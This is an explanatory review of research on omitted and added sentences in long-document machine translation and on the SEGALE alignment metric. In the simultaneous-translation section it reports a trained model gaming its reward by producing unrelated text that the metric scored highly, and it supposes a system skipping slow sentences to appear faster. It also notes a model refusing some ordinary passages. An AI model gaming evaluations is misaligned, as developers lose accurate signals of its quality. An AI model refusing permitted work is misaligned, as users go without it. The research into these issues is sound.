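In *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents*, Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) had three small language models translate documents from the 2024 WMT evaluation. When the models translated a whole document in a single turn, their translations of the ten longest documents were clearly shorter than the references, which suggests omissions. The gap was smaller when the models translated each paragraph separately, and also when they received one paragraph per turn in a conversation and could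 look back at the earlier ones.

Length is only a rough sign of omission, since a concise translation can be complete. Hu and colleagues couldn't compute COMET for the single-turn translations because they didn't know which part of the output belonged to which source segment, but they did compute BLEU over whole documents. For Llama 3.1 8B, BLEU rose from 20.7 for single-turn translation to 22.9 for multi-turn translation, and to 23.2 when the model also saw the whole source first. For GPT-4o-mini, the three scores were 32.0, 31.7 and 32.5, so that model probably lost little content at these lengths.

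Much shorter texts can cause the same problem in languages with less training data. In *AFRIDOC-MT*, Alabi, Azime and colleagues (2025) tested translation between English and Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, using health and technology articles. They gave the models ten sentences at a time. Some language models wrote too little, repeated words and phrases, or used the wrong language, especially when translating into the African languages. Human evaluators also found that translating sentence by sentence gave better documents. GPT-4o's automatic scores were about the same either way.

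### How SEGALE finds the gaps

One shortcut is to join all the sentences and score the document as a single text, if it fits within the metric's input limit. Wang, Ding and colleagues tried this with MetricX-24 on WMT documents of up to 1,024 tokens. They deleted one or two sentences from the translation to imitate omissions, or from the source and reference to imitate additions, which left extra sentences in the translation. They concluded from the correlation between the metric's scores and human scores that the metric had limited sensitivity to both errors, with or without a reference. The test measured how well the metric ranked documents, so it doesn't show how much a missing sentence lowered the score.

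Their alternative, SEGALE (short for segment, align and evaluate), works as follows:

1. A program splits the translation into sentences.
2. An encoder turns each sentence, and each run of neighbouring sentences, into a vector.
3. An alignment program called Vecalign finds the cheapest way to pair blocks of source sentences with blocks of translated sentences, in order. A pair costs less if the two blocks are closer in meaning. The program can also leave a sentence unpaired, which creates a null alignment and costs a set amount, the skip cost.
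4. SEGALE lowers the skip cost in small steps and repeats the alignment. It stops when the average cost of a pair falls below 0.3 or more than 15% of the alignments are null, both signs of excessive skipping. It then goes back to the previous alignment.
5. An existing metric scores each pair. Each null alignment gets the worst possible score, which is 0 for COMET and 25 for MetricX. SEGALE reports the average score and the share of null alignments.

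The skip cost is set as a percentile of the costs of one-to-one pairs. It starts at the 20th percentile and falls by half a percentile per step.

Suppose a cabin announcement has ten sentences and its translation has nine, because sentence 6, about seat belts, is missing. Sentence 9 is translated very freely. With made-up numbers, the alignment program gives an ordinary sentence pair a penalty of 0.35 and the free one a penalty of 0.71. The program can skip sentence 6, or it can merge it with sentence 5 and pair both with the translation of sentence 5. The merged pair has a penalty of 0.75, which is 0.40 more than sentence 5 alone, so the program skips sentence 6 only when the penalty for skipping is below 0.40.

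| Skip cost | Sentence 6 | Sentence 9 | Null alignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.43, 0.41 | merged with sentence 5 | paired | 0 of 9 |
| 0.39, 0.37 | skipped | paired | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.35 | skipped | skipped, and so is its translation | 3 of 11 (27%) |

At a skip penalty of 0.35, skipping both versions of sentence 9 adds 0.70 to the total penalty, less than pairing them would add. The null share now exceeds 15%, so SEGALE returns to the alignment at 0.37, where one in ten alignments is null. If COMET gives each of the nine pairs 0.85, the document scores 9 × 0.85 / 10, or 0.765. If the program had kept the merged pair and COMET had given it 0.60, the document would score 0.82, with no null alignments.

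The missing sentence counts for 25 points, five times as much as a major omission in MQM. If MetricX gives every pair 2 points, the missing sentence raises the average from 2 to 4.3.

Taken literally, the 15% limit also restricts what the search can find. In a text of five sentences, one missing sentence is already 20%, so SEGALE would undo the step that found it. Because the order is fixed, SEGALE may also count a sentence moved to a different paragraph as an omission in one place and an addition in the other.

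### Tests with deleted sentences

Wang, Ding and colleagues tested SEGALE on the 2024 WMT data for English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. They removed the sentence boundaries from the translations, as if a model had translated each document in one pass. They compared SEGALE with the correct alignments and with mwerSegmenter, a 2005 program that splits a translation into the segments whose words differ least from the reference sentences. The table gives the Kendall correlation between COMET's document scores and human scores, and the null share.

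| Change to the data | Correct alignments | SEGALE | mwerSegmenter | True null share | SEGALE's null share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.287 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 10% of translated sentences removed | 0.352 | 0.349 | 0.218 | 10% | 5.8% |
| 10% of source and reference sentences removed | 0.385 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 10% | 11.2% |
| 10% of source sentences merged with a neighbour | 0.310 | 0.307 | 0.261 | 0% | 1.2% |

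The older program did worst when sentences were missing from the translation. The version tested can't leave a reference sentence unmatched, so it cuts pieces off the neighbouring sentences to fill the gap. The averages don't show how much the results differed between languages. For English–German, the older program's correlation was 0.12, compared with 0.34 for SEGALE. For Japanese–Chinese, the two were close, at 0.34 and 0.36.

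The high correlations with missing sentences partly result from the test's design. No annotator had scored the deleted sentences, so the team assigned each one 25 points as its human score, the same penalty that SEGALE gives with MetricX. Any method that detects the gap and applies the worst score will therefore agree well with these assigned scores. The test doesn't show that people would consider a missing sentence as bad as five major errors.

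SEGALE's null share is less reliable than its scores. It reported 5.8% when 10% of the sentences were missing, so it failed to detect at least four in ten of the missing sentences. Merging, as in the seat belt example, is a likely reason. The 15% limit may also contribute, because the WMT documents average only about five segments, but SEGALE still reported 11.2% under the same limit in the test with additions. Wang, Ding and colleagues raised the null share from 4.2% to 5.8% by training the encoder on examples in which one of two sentences was missing from the translation.

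SEGALE also reported null alignments in 0.7% to 1.2% of cases that had none. A null share of 1% is therefore weak evidence of missing text, but a share of 10% or more is a strong warning sign.

### Chapters and books

To test longer texts, Wang, Ding and colleagues took one Chinese book from WMT's literary translation task and cut it into chunks of about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Seven open-weight models translated each chunk into English in one pass: EuroLLM 9B, Aya Expanse 8B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 14B and 72B. Most translated much worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, although nearly all could write up to 8,000. The share of null alignments rose at the same time. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM wrote a summary instead of a translation. Only Qwen2.5 72B stayed fairly stable. It improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens, perhaps because it could use the extra context.

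Newer models can manage longer texts. *Index-Translate* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had seven models translate passages of up to 64,000 tokens in one pass and scored the results with SEGALE and COMET. The table gives six of the models' scores on Chinese web novels translated into English.

| Model | 4K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
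| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| North-Small-Translate | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Hy-MT2-30B | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Index-NativeLong-2B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Index-NativeLong-9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

If the matched parts of Qwen3.8 Flash's translations were as good at 64K as at 4K, the fall in score from 0.80 to 0.49 implies that roughly 38% of the blocks had no match. The true share is probably lower, because the model also left sentences unfinished or in Chinese, which would reduce the scores of matched blocks.

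Unmatched blocks can also be additions. If a model translated 100 sentences well and then repeated all of them, half the alignments would be null and its score would halve, although nothing was missing. Li and colleagues found that Hy-MT2 sometimes stopped after a short fragment, while North could repeat itself endlessly on long inputs. North's results above 16K tokens are also for lengths that the model does not officially support.

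Scores depend on more than length. On English books translated into Chinese, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.90 at 4K and 0.89 at 64K, excluding passages it refused to translate. Li and colleagues built two of the models compared, the Index models, and had used the same test passages during development. They left out Gemini 3.8 Flash because it can write at most 65,536 tokens, and they included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The results therefore don't show how much the strongest models of 2026 omit when they translate a book in one pass.

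Training may explain the early stops. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the length a model can reliably write depends on the lengths it saw during fine-tuning. The results of Index-NativeLong fit this, since Li and colleagues trained it on complete translations of long book passages. In a separate test with a two-billion-parameter model, training on sequences of 128,000 tokens instead of 4,000 raised the average score by about 0.05, with the same later fine-tuning.

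Users can avoid the length problem by translating a book in chunks, but this can make the translation less consistent. In a text about glacial history, Index-NativeLong-9B distinguished "ice age" from "glacials", the cold periods within an ice age. Qwen3.8 Flash, translating in chunks, confused the two even with a glossary covering the whole source.

A compromise is to translate in chunks and then have a model revise the whole text. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) tested this on long literary excerpts with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and also tested translating each excerpt whole before revising it. The prompt told the models to avoid unjustified omissions and additions. But revision may not restore missing passages. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine language models revise literary translations. Human evaluators found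 that the revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with small and inconsistent gains in adequacy.

### Judges that mark fewer errors in long texts

A language model that reads the whole source and translation and lists the errors would not need a separate alignment program. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, tested whether text length affects this kind of evaluation. They gave GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models the same WMT translations as single segments, as whole documents and in groups of five documents. The source and translation together averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, respectively.

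The models marked significantly fewer errors in the same text when they read more of it at once, although the total should not depend on how much they read at a time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also became worse at ranking translation systems. This is probably because the models tend to give short answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error list for a whole document averaged about 300 tokens, while its lists for the document's separate segments totaled about 1,000. In a collection of ordinary chats, 99% of responses were shorter than 516 tokens. Showing the models five examples of the right length barely helped.

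It worked better to show the model the full document but ask about one sentence of the translation at a time. The number of marked errors then stayed fairly stable. But this method never checks a source sentence that has no translation, so, as Domhan and Zhu acknowledge, it can't penalise the omission of entire sentences. A judge that went through the source sentence by sentence instead could overlook whole added sentences.

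Domhan and Zhu therefore prefer fine-tuning where possible. They trained GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples of all three lengths, and its error counts also became more stable. Their results combine all error types, so they don't show how many missing sentences the trained model found.

Tan and colleagues used the sentence-by-sentence judge to compare translations of single segments with translations of chunks of up to about 2,048 words. GPT-5.2 scored 83.4 on segments and 90.0 on chunks, and GPT-4o scored 81.1 and 86.4. Whole sentences missing from the chunk translations would not have lowered these scores. To check for omissions, the team also computed BLEU over whole documents. BLEU was higher with chunks for five of the nine models and lower for four, including GPT-4o, which fell from 38.2 to 37.2. No model lost more than one point, so large omissions are unlikely, but BLEU is too crude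 to rule out a few missing sentences.

Language models also have trouble doing the alignment themselves. *When Do Agents Help?* tested them on matching classical texts with their translations. On whole documents, a single request recovered 71.5% of the alignment on average, and 49% for one text. An agent that could split up the work and check its results did better on long documents.

### Simultaneous speech translation

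Simultaneous translation systems translate speech as it is spoken, sometimes for hours, so evaluators again have to match each part of the translation to its source sentence. Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026), in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, report that omissions and additions are frequent in such translation. They transcribed the translated speech and used SEGALE to align the transcript with the source. On English–Chinese conference talks, SEGALE divided the text correctly in 90.9% of cases, compared with 79.1% for SoftSegmenter, a newer alternative to mwerSegmenter.

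Developers can also use SEGALE in training. Ouyang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech*, had a model produce 16 translations of each stretch of speech and rewarded it for quality and speed. Each null alignment received the worst MetricX score and a ten-second delay.

With mwerSegmenter instead, the model learned to produce unrelated text that still scored well. For the sentence "There is a technique element too", it produced the Chinese for "Yes, I understand. Thank you." MetricX gave this an almost perfect score, 0.53 points from the best possible. mwerSegmenter always pairs each reference sentence with some part of the output, and MetricX did not detect that the two were unrelated. SEGALE can treat the unrelated text as a null alignment, so MetricX never scores it.

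SEGALE can't detect a missing phrase if the rest of the sentence is present. Ouyang and colleagues compared 100 outputs from before and after training and found omissions in 6% of the trained model's translations. One left out the explanation that parts of a program "are grayed out". Ouyang and colleagues suspect that MetricX puts too much weight on fluency, which may lead the model to skip minor details.

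Some omissions are useful in simultaneous translation because they help the system keep up. Xue and colleagues found that translated Japanese speech usually took longer than the English original. By the end of talks lasting about ten minutes, the translation was more than 200 seconds behind. Chinese speech was usually shorter than the English, and the delay stayed much smaller. A human interpreter who falls behind may drop repetitions and filler. In one of Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation prompts, a good translation has to convey the key information and the speaker's intention without unnecessary verbosity. Evaluators then have to decide which content the output should convey, as they do with a summary.

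SEGALE gives a skipped "Let me go back one slide" the same worst score as a skipped research finding. The two teams also treat the timing of skipped sentences differently. Xue and colleagues leave null alignments out of the delay calculation, so a system that skipped the sentences it was slowest to translate would appear faster, although its quality score would fall. Ouyang and colleagues apply a ten-second penalty, so skipping a sentence would usually increase the average delay.
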